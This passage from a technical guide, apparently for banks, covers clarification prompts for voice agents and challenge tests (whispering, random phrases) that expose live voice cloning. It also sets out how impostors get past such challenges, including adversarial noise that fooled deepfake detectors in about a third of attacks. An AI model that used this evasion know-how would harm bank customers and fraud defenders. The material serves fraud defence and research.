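| Injection or a compromised phone | Signs of tampering on the device | Move to a different device | No |
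| Backdoor in the recogniser | A recogniser from another source disagrees | Keep the audio and use the other recogniser | Perhaps, but the backdoor remains |
| Impossible or out-of-scope request | Clear words that match no permitted task | Explain what the service can do | No |
| Archived, uploaded or legal recording | The speaker isn't on the line | Look for the original and other evidence | None exists |

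Several rows will often apply together, since an impostor can also call from a noisy street. When the stakes are low, the system should first deal with any fault it can fix. When a payment is involved, the bank can ask the caller to move somewhere quieter and still require approval in the app, because an impostor can blame a poor score on a bad line.

The signs in the table can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. For example, a neural codec and a cloned voice can leave almost the same traces. If the operator can't tell which is more likely, the safest choice is a response that works for both, which here is confirmation through a known channel.

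### When nobody can record again

Some audio can't be captured again, such as a historian's tape from 1974, a disputed voicemail in a court case, or a clip on a social network that seems to show a politician confessing to a crime. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists three options for a case that a model declines to decide: send it to a human expert, send it to a more powerful model, or collect more data. The first two are still available for archived audio, but collecting more data now means looking for the original file, another recording of the same event, or a witness who was in the room.

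Copying the file or cleaning it up adds no information about the speech. A copy closer to the source can help a great deal, because it may lack the compression that made the countermeasure's score unreliable. For a transcript, the archivist can mark the doubtful passage as unclear and list both "fifteen" and "fifty" instead of choosing one.

Courts need to take particular care to distinguish the strength of the evidence from the probability that a recording is fake. Wang and colleagues note that experts in forensic voice comparison already report log-likelihood ratios. Suppose a detector with the 5% error rates above flags a disputed recording. A flag is 19 times as likely if the recording is fake as if it is genuine. With even odds beforehand, the probability of a fake would be 95%. With the bank's odds of 99 to 1 in favour of genuine speech, it would be 16%. An expert who testifies that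 the recording is "95% likely to be fake" has assumed even odds, but the court should judge those odds because it has heard the rest of the evidence.

Even the figure of 19 holds only if the detector's error rates apply to recordings like this one. Checking that takes hundreds of labelled recordings made on the same old answering machine, which few laboratories have. When a laboratory can't check, the expert should report the result as inconclusive, and the court has to decide without it.

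## Asking an honest speaker to repeat

When a doubtful capture probably has an innocent cause, the wording of the system's next question affects how useful the second capture will be. The system should tell the caller what to change and ask for as little as possible.

### Choosing the question

| What the system knows | What it can ask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A signal check found a fault | "There's noise on the line. Could you move somewhere quieter and tell me the amount again?" | The caller can't move |
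| One part is missing | "I have a payment to Anna. How much would you like to send?" | "Anna" is wrong too |
| Two readings are close | "Was that one-five pounds or five-zero pounds?" | Neither is right |
| One reading is likely | "That's fifteen pounds, one-five, to Anna. Is that right?" | A distracted caller says yes without listening |
| The sound is good but the request fits no task | "I can make a payment, check a balance or block a card. Which would you like?" | The caller wants something else |
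| Speech has already failed | "Please type the amount on your keypad, then press hash." | The caller can't use a keypad, or the missing part is a name |

If the system asks "Fifteen or fifty?", the caller has to answer with one of the two words that the recogniser couldn't tell apart. Asking for the digits avoids this, because "one-five" and "five-zero" are hard to confuse. OpenAI's prompting guide for its voice models recommends reading numeric identifiers back digit by digit, because an error can go unnoticed when the number is read as a whole.

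When a system asks a caller to repeat something, it should give a cause only if it has measured one. If it reports background noise when the real problem is the caller's cold, he may move somewhere quieter, which won't help. "I didn't catch the amount" is accurate whatever the cause. The question should also repeat only what the caller has said, because adding a detail from the account, such as a surname, would give information to an impostor.

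Some doubts don't justify a question. Under the scoring rules in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, an agent should clear up ambiguity before an action it can't undo, but doesn't have to before a simple lookup. OpenAI's guide makes a similar distinction, and instructs developers to have the agent confirm the amount, recipient and consequence of a payment.

### Asking only for the missing words

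To ask for one missing part, the system has to know where the gap is. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, trained a scorer to find it while the person is still talking. They ran the same recogniser on two recordings of the same speech, one from a distant microphone and one from a close microphone. Where the two transcripts differed, a cleaner repetition would probably have helped, and the scorer learned to predict those places from the distant recording alone. An ordinary confidence score also tries to flag errors that repetition wouldn't fix, such as confusion between two words that sound the same.

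For each word, the scorer estimates how many errors a repetition would remove:

expected gain = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the probability of a fixable error at the word or just before it, d is the probability that the error consists of dropped words, and ℓ is the number of words dropped. With e = 0.8, d = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, the expected gain is 1.6 errors. Unlike an ordinary confidence score, this estimate counts dropped words.

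The system groups neighbouring words with high scores. It asks the speaker to repeat a group when the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty for interrupting plus a smaller penalty for each repeated word. The question quotes the words on either side of the gap, as in "I didn't catch what you said between 'Anna' and 'pounds'." A language model then fits the answer into the gap and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged.

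In one collection of meetings, the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong on the distant recordings. Asking removed 23% of those errors when a synthetic voice supplied the answers, and 16% when the answers came from the close microphone. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking anyone removed 6%.

Parashar and colleagues measure the burden on the speaker as interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word per minute. Reaching the 23% figure took a burden of 6, which is five interruptions a minute if each question covers four words (5 + 0.05 × 20). Few people would put up with that in a meeting, though a customer making a single payment might need only one question.

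The scorer also misses many errors. With the threshold set so that 70% of its flags were correct, it found about a third of the errors in those meetings and only 10% in one set of dinner-party recordings. So it can't replace reading back every payment.

### Ten ways to recover from a failed turn

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) directly compared possible responses to non-understandings, which are turns from which the system gets no usable meaning. These differ from misunderstandings, in which the system gets the wrong meaning and carries on. In the experiment, 46 people booked conference rooms by telephone through an automated system.

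For one group of callers, the system chose at random among ten responses to each non-understanding. A response counted as a success if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

| Response | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain progress so far and give example answers | 58.5% |
| Give example answers only | 56.5% |
| Ask the original question again | 49.2% |
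| Explain the question and give example answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask a longer version of the question | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The system used each response only 46 to 90 times, so small differences between them mean little. The top three were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were the bottom four.

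The measure is also biased toward moving on, which counts as a success even if the system never gets the information it first asked for. The room-booking system could stop asking about room size and start suggesting rooms. A bank's agent can ask for the payee first and come back to the amount, but it can't leave the amount out.

Repeating did badly partly because about 30% of non-understandings had nothing to do with the sound. Some callers said "erase reservation" to a system that recognized only "cancel" and "delete", and others asked for a room on "Monday or Tuesday", which it couldn't handle. Even a perfect repetition would fail in both cases. A modern agent built on a language model should cope with "erase", but it will still receive requests for things the service doesn't do, and example answers help with those.

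For the other group of callers, Bohus listened to the calls live and picked the response himself, with a second or two to decide. The success rate of asking for a repeat rose from 33.7% to 53.0%, the only clear improvement among the ten responses. This suggests that asking for a repeat works when the system has a reason to expect a better recording, for example after a door slams. A system can't match an expert listening to the call, but the signal checks provide some of the same information.

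When the system asked callers to repeat themselves, only 31% of their next turns were exact repetitions, so an operator can't count on getting the same words twice.

### Louder, slower and sometimes harder to recognise

People often speak more slowly, loudly and distinctly after a machine fails to understand them. Researchers call this hyperarticulation. With older recognisers, the exaggerated speech could cause another error, leading the caller to exaggerate even more.

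Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, studied callers correcting the mistakes of TOOT, an automated train information system. The recogniser got these corrections wrong more often than other turns. Hyperarticulation can't fully explain this, because many corrections weren't hyperarticulated and the recogniser still got those wrong more often than other turns. Whatever caused the first error, such as an unfamiliar accent, may also have caused the second.

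In the same study, the system misrecognised corrections more often than other turns but was no more likely to reject them, so a caller's correction could introduce a new mistake without warning. Corrections that came long after the error also tended to sound more exaggerated and to be harder to recognise. An agent should therefore check the amount straight away, before asking about the account and the date.

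Other researchers tried to adapt the recogniser. Levow (1998) wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem, *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog*. In *Phone Dependent Modeling of Hyperarticulated Effects*, Soltau and Waibel also report higher error rates on hyperarticulated speech and model its effects separately for different speech sounds.

It is not yet known whether recognisers from 2025 and 2026 still have this weakness. They are trained on far more varied speech, which may have reduced it. The recent experiments on clarification don't test for it because they simulate the replies. Parashar and colleagues used synthetic speech or the close-microphone recording of the original words, so none of the replies came from a person who had just been asked to repeat something.

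An operator can use its own calls to measure how well its system recognises repeated turns compared with ordinary ones, by having a person transcribe a few hundred repeated turns and an equal number of ordinary turns from the same callers. Comparing the repeats with all callers' first attempts would be misleading, because people who have to repeat themselves are often harder to recognise to begin with.

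Until there is better evidence, the safest prompts are those that don't encourage callers to exaggerate their speech. Bulyko, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2005), in *Error-correction detection and response generation in a spoken dialogue system*, found that callers behaved differently when the system used different wording, which could affect recognition. OpenAI's guide suggests "Sorry, could you repeat that clearly?" for unclear audio. "Clearly" may encourage a caller to shout or to separate every syllable, and shouting can clip the recording. Asking for the amount one digit at a time gives the caller a reason to say something different instead of repeating the same word more loudly.

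### Agents that guess instead of asking

OpenAI's guide tells developers to instruct the agent not to guess from unclear audio and not to use other software until the caller clarifies. If a caller gets cut off partway through an order number, the agent should say that it heard only part of the number and ask for it digit by digit. It should never repeat the same clarification request.

For background sound such as hold music, a television or a conversation between other people, the guide instead recommends giving the agent a "wait" action so that it can stay quiet. Without one, the agent may keep saying "I didn't catch that" to a television. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describe a separate timeout for long silences, after which the agent can check on the caller.

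Small wording changes in these instructions can matter. An OpenAI guide to an earlier model reports that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved the handling of noisy input, but it doesn't say by how much.

Without such instructions, many models guess. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio-language models on recordings with the key word hidden. In one recording, a speaker says "Boston is my favorite city" and noise covers "Boston". When asked which city the speaker liked most, the models named another city. Each response scored 1 if the model pointed out the gap and asked about it, 0.5 if it just declined to answer, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average scores for three of the models, scaled to 100.

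| Model | Correct answers, short dialogues with key word audible | Repair score, short dialogues | Repair score, longer recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

A model that always said "I don't know" would have a repair score of 50, so most of these results are very low. The instructions asked the models only to answer the question, which makes guessing more likely. Newer models have since replaced these. The most useful finding for a bank is that most models did worse when the noise covered only the key word, since a missing amount would be a similarly short gap.

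More recently, *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI collected names, phone numbers, email addresses and other exact values from a simulated caller. The agents had clear instructions that the record had to be exactly right, with a suggestion to check letter by letter when unsure. The caller was as helpful as possible, spelling accurately and correcting mistakes when the agent read a value back.

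Even so, the four configurations tested got between 14% and 41% of the tasks right under all three conditions (ordinary calls, noisy calls and calls with interruptions). A text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty was in listening and correcting. Results varied by type of value, from 60% for dates to 8% for email addresses and 2% for names of medicines.

The agents did ask questions, but often to little effect:

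| Agent | First capture wrong | Wrong captures that the agent checked | Checked errors that ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2, highest reasoning setting | 69% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 42% | 94% | 24% |

Grok checked nearly every value, right or wrong, but corrected only about a quarter of the errors it checked. Ray and Barres report that agents often kept the wrong value or invented a new one. Across 347 wrong first captures, agents ended up with the right value 35% of the time when they both asked for a spelling and read the value back, about 25% of the time when they did only one, and 10% of the time when they did neither. The agents chose when to take these steps, so the differences may partly reflect which errors were easier to fix.

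When the instructions told the agent to get a spelling or read the value back, correct it, confirm it and only then save it, success under all three conditions rose to between 37% and 54%. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. On calls with several values, checking each value before asking for the next, and retrying if it was wrong, raised success from 64% to 82%. A bank can do something similar by looking up the payee before it asks for the amount.

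*Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) also shows that asking often isn't enough. A language model judged about 60% of the paper's 141 clarification attempts both natural and effective. Many of the others were wordy or formulaic, or concerned slang and proper names, which are hard to clarify with a question. A payee's name is hard to clarify too, so spelling it or choosing it from a list in the app may work better than saying it again.

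Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* that an agent may also mistake a bystander's words for the user's own correction. If the agent asks "How much?" and a child shouts "Fifty!", the agent may transcribe the answer accurately and still pay the wrong amount. It should therefore read back the new amount too.

### How many times to ask

None of these studies measured how many requests a customer will tolerate before hanging up. Bohus and Rudnicky come closest, but they paid participants according to how many bookings they completed, which gave people a reason to persist. In their data, when non-understandings rose from 10% to 30% of a caller's turns, the expected chance of a successful booking fell from 90% to 52%. Each misunderstanding did more than twice as much damage as a non-understanding, so asking a question is usually better than guessing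 wrong.

Many of the system's requests were also unnecessary, because it had correctly understood about 40% of the turns it rejected for low confidence. In those cases, it could have asked a question such as "Did you say Thursday?", and the speaker would only have had to say "yes".

Repeated attempts work much less well for callers who are non-native English speakers than for native speakers. With randomly chosen responses, the system recovered from 56% of native speakers' failed turns but 34% of non-native speakers'. If attempts were independent, two more tries would leave 19% of native speakers' failed turns unresolved and 43% of non-native speakers'. The real gap may be wider, because an accent doesn't change between attempts.

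Better choices of response helped non-native speakers most. When Bohus picked the responses, non-native speakers' rate of successful bookings rose from 32% to 57%, while native speakers' rate stayed at 85%. Yet non-native speakers' average satisfaction was 2.67 out of 7 either way. The study included only 12 non-native speakers, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure effort as well as completed calls.

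Current agents don't seem to adjust to voices they handle poorly. In Ray and Barres' test, success rates for the best and worst synthetic voices differed by 15 to 28 percentage points, but no agent checked more often with its worst voice. Ray and Barres caution that these results aren't evidence about real groups of people. Parashar and colleagues warn that their system may interrupt people with under-represented accents more often, but they haven't measured this.

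The burden also adds up over many calls. In the earlier example, a detector queried 30% of calls from people with a speech impairment and 0.4% of everyone else's. At one call a week, a customer with an impairment would be queried about 16 times a year, and another customer about once every five years.

A sensible starting point is for the system to ask once for the missing part, ask again in a different form, and then switch to another channel. Bohus and Rudnicky describe a similar design, which is common, in which the system repeats its question after the first failure, gives more help after the second and transfers the caller to a person after the third. The operator can record how often each further attempt succeeds and how often callers hang up, and adjust the limit on attempts accordingly. A limit set for security may be stricter.

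A customer whose speech regularly causes failures shouldn't have to go through repeated attempts on every call. The bank can offer everyone the keypad, the app and a person at the start, so that nobody has to fail first or explain a disability. If the customer agrees, the bank can also save her preferred option and have the agent wait longer before treating her turn as finished. She needs a choice of options because a stroke that affects speech can also make a keypad hard to use. The person who answers needs the authority to make the payment.

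## Using the second capture to expose a cloned voice

Suppose a countermeasure gives a clean-sounding call a low score, so the bank's agent asks the caller to say the sentence again. If the caller is using a live voice converter, the second capture will also have the customer's voice, the right words and natural timing. It comes from the same software as the first, so the countermeasure will probably give it much the same score. To learn something new, the bank has to ask for something the converter does badly.

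### Random phrases and vocal tasks

If the bank asks for a fixed sentence, an impostor may also have an old recording of the customer saying it. Choosing the words at random solves that problem. If the bank picks three words from a list of 1,000, there are a billion possible phrases, so a stored recording will almost never match.

A random phrase doesn't stop live voice conversion, because the impostor can simply read it out. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, make this objection to rtCAPTCHA, an earlier system that relied on impostors being unable to fake a voice fast enough. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that converters now work with delays of less than a tenth of a second. It also describes a video call in which scammers used live conversion to talk a victim into 15 money transfers.

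A vocal task requires the caller to speak in a different way, such as whispering. Developers train most voice converters on ordinary speech, in which the vocal folds vibrate. The vocal folds hardly vibrate in a whisper, so the converter has to process and produce sounds that were rare in its training data. The output may be distorted or may not be a whisper, and either fault is easier to detect than a flaw in ordinary speech.

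A bank can combine the two by asking the speaker to whisper "the green kettle is behind the door," which rules out old recordings and also strains a live voice converter.

### What a challenge needs

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, set four requirements. The caller must be able to do the task on a phone, the task must make a live clone worse, the system must be able to vary it at random, and ideally a person can check the result. Several tasks that they tried fall short on one of these:

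| Requirement | Task that falls short | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possible on a phone | Talking over music | A mobile caller needs a second device to play it |
| Hard to convert | Speaking slowly | Converters handle it almost as well as ordinary speech |
| Random | Coughing | It contains no words to vary, so a stored cough would do |
| Verifiable | Clapping | Converters turn claps into noise that the automatic check accepts |

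### D-CAPTCHA step by step

Yasur and colleagues built a system called D-CAPTCHA for screening suspicious calls. It works as follows:

1. The system asks the caller to state his name and records the answer.
2. It picks a task at random, then a random version of it, such as which song to hum. A synthetic voice reads out the instructions, and a tone marks the start.
3. **Time:** the caller has to begin within about one second of the tone.
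4. **Realism:** a deepfake detector scores the response for signs of a clone.
5. **Task completion:** a classifier checks that the response contains the requested task.
6. **Identity:** a speaker model compares the response with the recording of the name.
7. If the response passes every check, the system plays the name to the person receiving the call, who decides whether to accept it.

Each check blocks a way of evading the others. The time limit stops an impostor from preparing the response with slower, better software. An impostor who stays silent or does something easier fails the task check, and one who turns off the converter and uses his own voice fails the identity check. He therefore has to perform the task through the converter, which is when the realism check is most likely to detect the cloned voice.

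The identity check compares the caller's recordings only with each other, so an impostor who uses his own voice throughout passes it. D-CAPTCHA relies on the person receiving the call to notice that the voice is wrong. A bank's agent doesn't know what the customer sounds like, so a bank would have to compare the name recording with the customer's enrolled voice instead.

Yasur and colleagues consider most tasks that use non-vocal sounds, alone or combined with speech, ineffective against an advanced attacker. A clap doesn't identify anyone, so the attacker can turn the voice converter off and clap. If asked to talk while clapping, he can convert his speech and then add the claps from another microphone. The identity check was also weak for humming and coughing, which carry little of a person's voice.

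They tested nine tasks with 20 volunteers. They made the clones with StarGANv2-VC, the best of five converters in a listening test. It fooled volunteers in that test 46% of the time, even though they were expecting fakes. They set each of the realism, task and identity checks to reject 1% of genuine responses. If those errors were independent, about 3% of honest callers would fail at least one check. The measured rate was between 0% and 2.3%, depending on the task.

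With those settings, D-CAPTCHA caught 89% to 100% of clones, with an accuracy of 91% to 100%. The best ordinary detector caught 66% of clones in normal speech while rejecting 1% of genuine recordings, with an accuracy of 71%.

Challenges didn't help every detector, though. On ordinary speech, a neural network called SpecRNet was the best of the five detectors tested, with an AUROC of 0.952. When people talked and clapped, its AUROC fell to 0.538, close to guessing, while an older statistical detector's rose from 0.949 to 0.978. A detector that works on normal calls may not work on whispers or songs.

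Yasur and colleagues didn't test the time limit, so nobody knows how many honest callers would need more than a second to start. The limit also no longer excludes fast voice converters. *MeanVC* (2025) describes one with a total delay of 0.21 seconds on an ordinary processor, which leaves the impostor nearly 0.8 seconds to react to the tone. The limit may still stop someone who has to type the words into a speech synthesiser.

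Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *D-CAPTCHA++*, rebuilt the system and attacked it with converted speech that also contained inaudible adversarial noise. About 32% of the attacks got past the deepfake detectors and about 31% past the task classifiers. After they retrained both on adversarial examples, the rates fell to 2.3% and 0.6%. They didn't send the attacks through a phone line, which might have removed some of the noise, and they couldn't guarantee that the altered speech would pass the identity check.

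Preparing the attack took 51,270 queries to the models. A bank would make this kind of preparation much harder by limiting how often anyone can attempt a challenge and not telling callers which check they failed.

### Comparing 20 vocal tasks

Mittal and colleagues ran a much larger test. They recorded 100 people, half on phones and half on computers, which gave 18,600 genuine recordings. For most tasks, each person read ten sentences. They then used the voice converter FreeVC to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, which produced 1.6 million usable fakes.

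They scored each recording by how badly the speech had degraded:

M = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if a classifier finds the requested task in the recording and 0 if it doesn't. W is the share of the sentence's word information missing from a transcript. R is an automatic rating of sound quality out of 5.

Suppose a customer whispers a sentence, with W = 0.15 and R = 4. Her score is (0 + 0.15 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.12. An impostor whispers the same sentence, but the converter outputs ordinary speech with W = 0.3 and R = 4.5, so his score is (1 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.47. When Mittal and colleagues needed a fixed threshold, they counted any score above 0.25 as fake.

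The table shows how well this score separated clones from genuine speech for the ten tasks they selected, one they rejected, and ordinary speech. It also shows how often human listeners judged that a genuine speaker had done the task properly.

| Task | AUROC | Genuine attempts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Talk over instrumental music | 98% | 96% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97% | 87% |
| Read out a foreign sentence | 97% | 99% |
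| Whisper | 92% | 95% |
| Talk over another voice | 90% | 92% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 86% | 87% |
| Keep the mouth still | 85% | 86% |
| Talk over a song | 85% | 100% |
| Sound happy or sad | 82% | 90% |
| Speak softly | 71% | 86% |
| Hold the nose (rejected) | 63% | 43% |
| No task | 56% | – |

Converters often failed because their output omitted the task. When the task involved instrumental music, the task classifier's pass rate was 96 percentage points lower for clones than for genuine recordings, presumably because the converter removed the music. But an impostor could add the music back after conversion, so Yasur and colleagues rate talking over a recording as ineffective against an advanced attacker. Whispering and cupping the mouth are safer because they change the speech itself.

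Over the ten selected tasks, the average AUROC was 88.7%, compared with 56.0% on ordinary speech. This comparison overstates the benefit of the tasks. Mittal and colleagues chose the ten tasks after seeing the results on the same recordings, and the average for the full set was 74.4%. The score is also poor at detecting clones in ordinary speech, because one of its three parts measures whether the caller did a task, and ordinary speech has no task.

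In a fairer comparison in the paper's appendix, an ordinary deepfake detector had an AUROC of 85.0% on speech without a task and averaged 86.1% over the ten tasks. An operator who already has a good detector should therefore expect an improvement of a few percentage points rather than 33.

Participants made the recordings in a web-based experiment, so their speech didn't pass through a phone line. That matters especially for whispering, because a phone's noise suppression may treat a whisper as background noise, and a narrowband line removes its higher frequencies. A bank has to test each task on its own lines before using it.

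### Judging the responses: people and machines

Someone still has to decide whether a response is genuine. For a listening test, Mittal and colleagues selected 6,174 recordings, half genuine and half cloned. They chose speakers whose voices were already similar and kept only high-quality clips, which made the clones harder to spot. Three people judged each recording, and the majority decided.

People were right 72.6% of the time overall, compared with 87.7% for the automatic score. They were right 52% of the time on ordinary speech, barely better than chance, but averaged 75% across the ten tasks. They did best when the speaker talked over music, at about 90%, and worst when the speaker said foreign sentences or kept their mouth still, at about 59%.

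In a second study, 91 people judged recordings, saw the machine's verdict and could then change their minds. Their final accuracy was 79.4%. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they corrected themselves in 781 of 1,720 cases (45.4%). When they were right and the machine was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 216 of 726 cases (29.8%). Giving a reason for the verdict made no significant difference. A manager should count an employee's agreement with the machine as a second opinion only if the employee judged the recording before seeing the verdict.

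Mittal and colleagues also tried a combined procedure in which the machine overruled the person whenever it was more confident. People made 56% of the decisions, and accuracy rose to 84.5%, still about three percentage points below the machine alone. The researchers defend keeping people involved because software makes mistakes and a bank can't recover a call after hanging up.

The combined procedure was right 88.4% of the time on ordinary speech but only about 84% on average over the ten tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Mittal and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that challenges help human listeners more reliably than they help software, at least on these recordings.

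These accuracies all come from sets with equal numbers of genuine and cloned voices. Mittal and colleagues also note that people tended to mistake genuine speech for fake. That tendency would be a bigger problem for a bank than the accuracy figures suggest, because most flagged callers are genuine.

Passing a challenge is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that a caller is genuine. If the machine's 87.7% accuracy applied equally to both groups, a genuine caller would be about seven times as likely to pass as a clone. The ratio was 19 for the countermeasure in the earlier example, which had a 5% error rate. How much the challenge adds to the first score depends on how often both are wrong about the same callers.

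### How quickly challenges age

Mittal and colleagues report that six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks were ineffective against FreeVC, a newer converter than the one Yasur and colleagues used. They count a task as ineffective if its AUROC is roughly 70% or less. The AUROC was 57% for imitating an accent, 54% for coughing or whistling, and 51% for clapping. The two studies used different detectors and scores, so the newer converter may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the bank shouldn't rely on a published list of tasks without repeating the test.

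There seems to be no published test of either set of tasks against voice converters from 2025 or 2026. Whether anyone has tried them on speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and generate speech directly, is also unclear. Mittal and colleagues themselves didn't test commercial voice-cloning services such as ElevenLabs. What newer research shows is how well converters now handle some of the skills that the tasks depend on:

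- **Speed:** *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a processing delay below the 40 to 60 milliseconds that it considers typical of an earlier type of converter.
- **Singing:** according to *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025), one part of that contest required teams to change the singing style of people whose voices weren't in the training data.
- **Whispered input:** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WhisperVC*, convert whispers into normal speech, with about 17% of characters wrong in a transcript of the result.
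- **Whispered output:** *WhispSynth* (2026) tested a converter called Seed-VC on turning normal speech into whispers. The result resembled the target speaker but didn't sound much like whispering, with an average rating of 2.18 on a kind of scale that usually runs from 1 to 5.

The whispering results are encouraging for banks but indirect. To pass this challenge, an impostor would have to whisper into the converter and get a whisper out, which neither paper tests. *WhispSynth* also presents a method for generating more natural whispers, so this task may become less effective over time too. Zhang, Tian and Duan (2025) write in *Conan* that live converters still have trouble preserving what was said, sounding natural and imitating unfamiliar voices. This suggests that challenges can still work, but it doesn't identify which ones.

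In *DF-Captcha*, an early proposal for these challenges, Mirsky (2022) argues that defenders will stay ahead because adding a task is easier than building a converter that can handle it. Mittal and colleagues similarly claim that some audio challenge will always defeat converters. Nobody has shown this, and new tasks take work too. An operator has to record honest people doing the task, train a classifier to recognise it, and test it on clones made with current converters, while an impostor may only have to download a newer program.

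Evidence from video also shows that tasks differ widely in how well they expose a fake. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested two live face-swap programs in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six people took part in 108 sessions, keeping still for two seconds and then following random instructions, such as turning their heads or covering part of their faces.

A face-swap detector had an AUROC of 0.878 while people kept still and 0.988 when averaged over the actions. Some of that gain may come from having more footage, since the first figure uses one short segment and the second uses several. Among the individual types of action, turning or leaning the head seemed to help, though the margin of error included no benefit, and facial expressions made no clear difference.

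Covering part of the face made detection worse for one program, FaceFusion, where the AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.910 for keeping still. This may be because the researchers had turned on a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, but they didn't repeat the test with it off. Developers could add a similar feature to a voice converter to handle a popular vocal task.

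Responses were also slower in attacks, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Average response time alone was weak evidence, separating the sessions with an AUROC of 0.732, and it included processing and transmission delays. The full system rejected 11% of genuine sessions. The study tested only faces, so it doesn't show which vocal tasks still work.

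### Callers who can't do the task

Failing the task check adds a third of a point to the score, enough to exceed the threshold of 0.25 even if every word is clear and the sound is perfect. A customer who can't whisper is therefore certain to be scored as fake.

Customers who can whisper will sometimes fail too. The whisper classifier recognised 90% of whispers from ten people who weren't in its training data. If the bank asked the 495 genuine callers flagged in the earlier example to whisper, about 50 would fail for this reason alone.

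Other tasks also exclude some people. The man with the cold may not be able to raise his pitch, and someone with aphasia may struggle with an unfamiliar sentence. A caller on a crowded bus may be able to sing but not want to. Holding the nose is a simple task, but listeners judged only 43% of genuine attempts correct. Mittal and colleagues leave adjusting thresholds for people with speech impediments to future work.

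Letting callers swap one vocal task for another gives an impostor more attempts. It is better to offer a check that doesn't depend on the voice, such as approval in the bank's app or a key exchange like CallShield's. The bank should let callers choose this check without giving a reason, and should save the preference for customers who will need it again.

### Staff who feel awkward asking

Asking a customer to whisper a sentence about a kettle can feel absurd or rude, especially if the customer is angry or important. In the Fideuram case, the chairman would have had to ask this of a man he believed was a senior partner at a law firm. Yasur and colleagues warn that people may ignore signs of a fake to avoid rejecting someone they know, which is one of their reasons for automating the checks.

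Mirsky's design avoids some of the awkwardness by sending the challenge as a recorded message. The employee sees whether the caller passed and the system's confidence in that result, and can listen to the response or request another challenge. The bank can also decide in advance which requests trigger a challenge, such as a large payment to a new payee. The employee can then truthfully tell the caller that everyone making such a payment has to do it, without accusing anyone of being a fake.

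Callers may mind the challenge less than staff expect. Mittal and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to do each of the ten selected tasks, and the median answer was "willing" or "very willing" for every task. Each took about six seconds. But these people had signed up for a study and agreed to be recorded, so a customer trying to pay an urgent bill may be less patient. Neither Mittal's team nor Yasur's measured whether employees would issue the challenge. A bank can find out by running a trial and counting how often staff skip a required challenge.

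## Combining the first and second readings

After a second capture, the bank has two countermeasure scores and two transcripts of the same request, and the scores or the transcripts may differ. The bank should decide how to combine them before the calls come in, because otherwise an employee with an impatient caller on the line can use whichever capture lets the payment through.

### Five rules for two scores

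| Rule | What it assumes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest capture | The first capture contains nothing worth keeping | Customers whose line has cleared, and impostors who have changed software |
| Trust the higher score | Genuine callers rarely fail twice for the same reason | Genuine callers, and impostors with attempts to spare |
| Accept if either capture passes | Genuine callers rarely fail twice for the same reason | Genuine callers, and impostors with attempts to spare |
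| Accept only if both pass | Spoofs rarely pass twice for the same reason | The bank, at the expense of customers on poor lines |
| Add the log-likelihood ratios | The scores are calibrated and their errors are independent | Genuine callers with one borderline failure |

Trusting the higher score gives the same decisions as accepting on either pass, provided both captures face the same threshold.

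Suppose the bank recorded all 10,000 callers in the earlier example twice, and the countermeasure made independent 5% errors each time. Using only the second recording would reject 495 genuine callers and accept 5 spoofs, the same as recording once, because it ignores the first recording. Accepting callers who pass either check would reject about 25 genuine callers and accept about 10 spoofs. Accepting only callers who pass both would reject 965 genuine callers and accept about one spoof per 40,000 calls.

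Adding log-likelihood ratios can lead to either of those last outcomes, depending on the stakes. One pass and one flag cancel out, leaving the probability of a spoof at its initial 1%. If accepting a spoof costs 1,000 and rejecting a customer costs 20, accepting is cheaper when that probability is below about 2%, so one pass is enough. If accepting a spoof costs 100,000, the limit drops to 0.02%, and the bank needs two passes, which lower the probability to 0.003%.

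Adding the scores also accounts for how badly a caller failed. Suppose one caller scores −1 and then 3, and another scores −6 and then 3. A rule that accepts anyone who passes either reading would accept both. Their totals are 2 and −3, which correspond to spoof probabilities of about 0.1% and 17%, so the bank should accept only the first caller.

### The 590 flagged calls, captured again

The bank would normally ask only the 590 flagged callers to speak again. Requiring two passes would mean refusing all of them, since they have already failed once. The other pass-or-fail rules are all equivalent to accepting anyone whose second capture passes.

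| What happens to flagged calls | Genuine callers rejected | Spoofs accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
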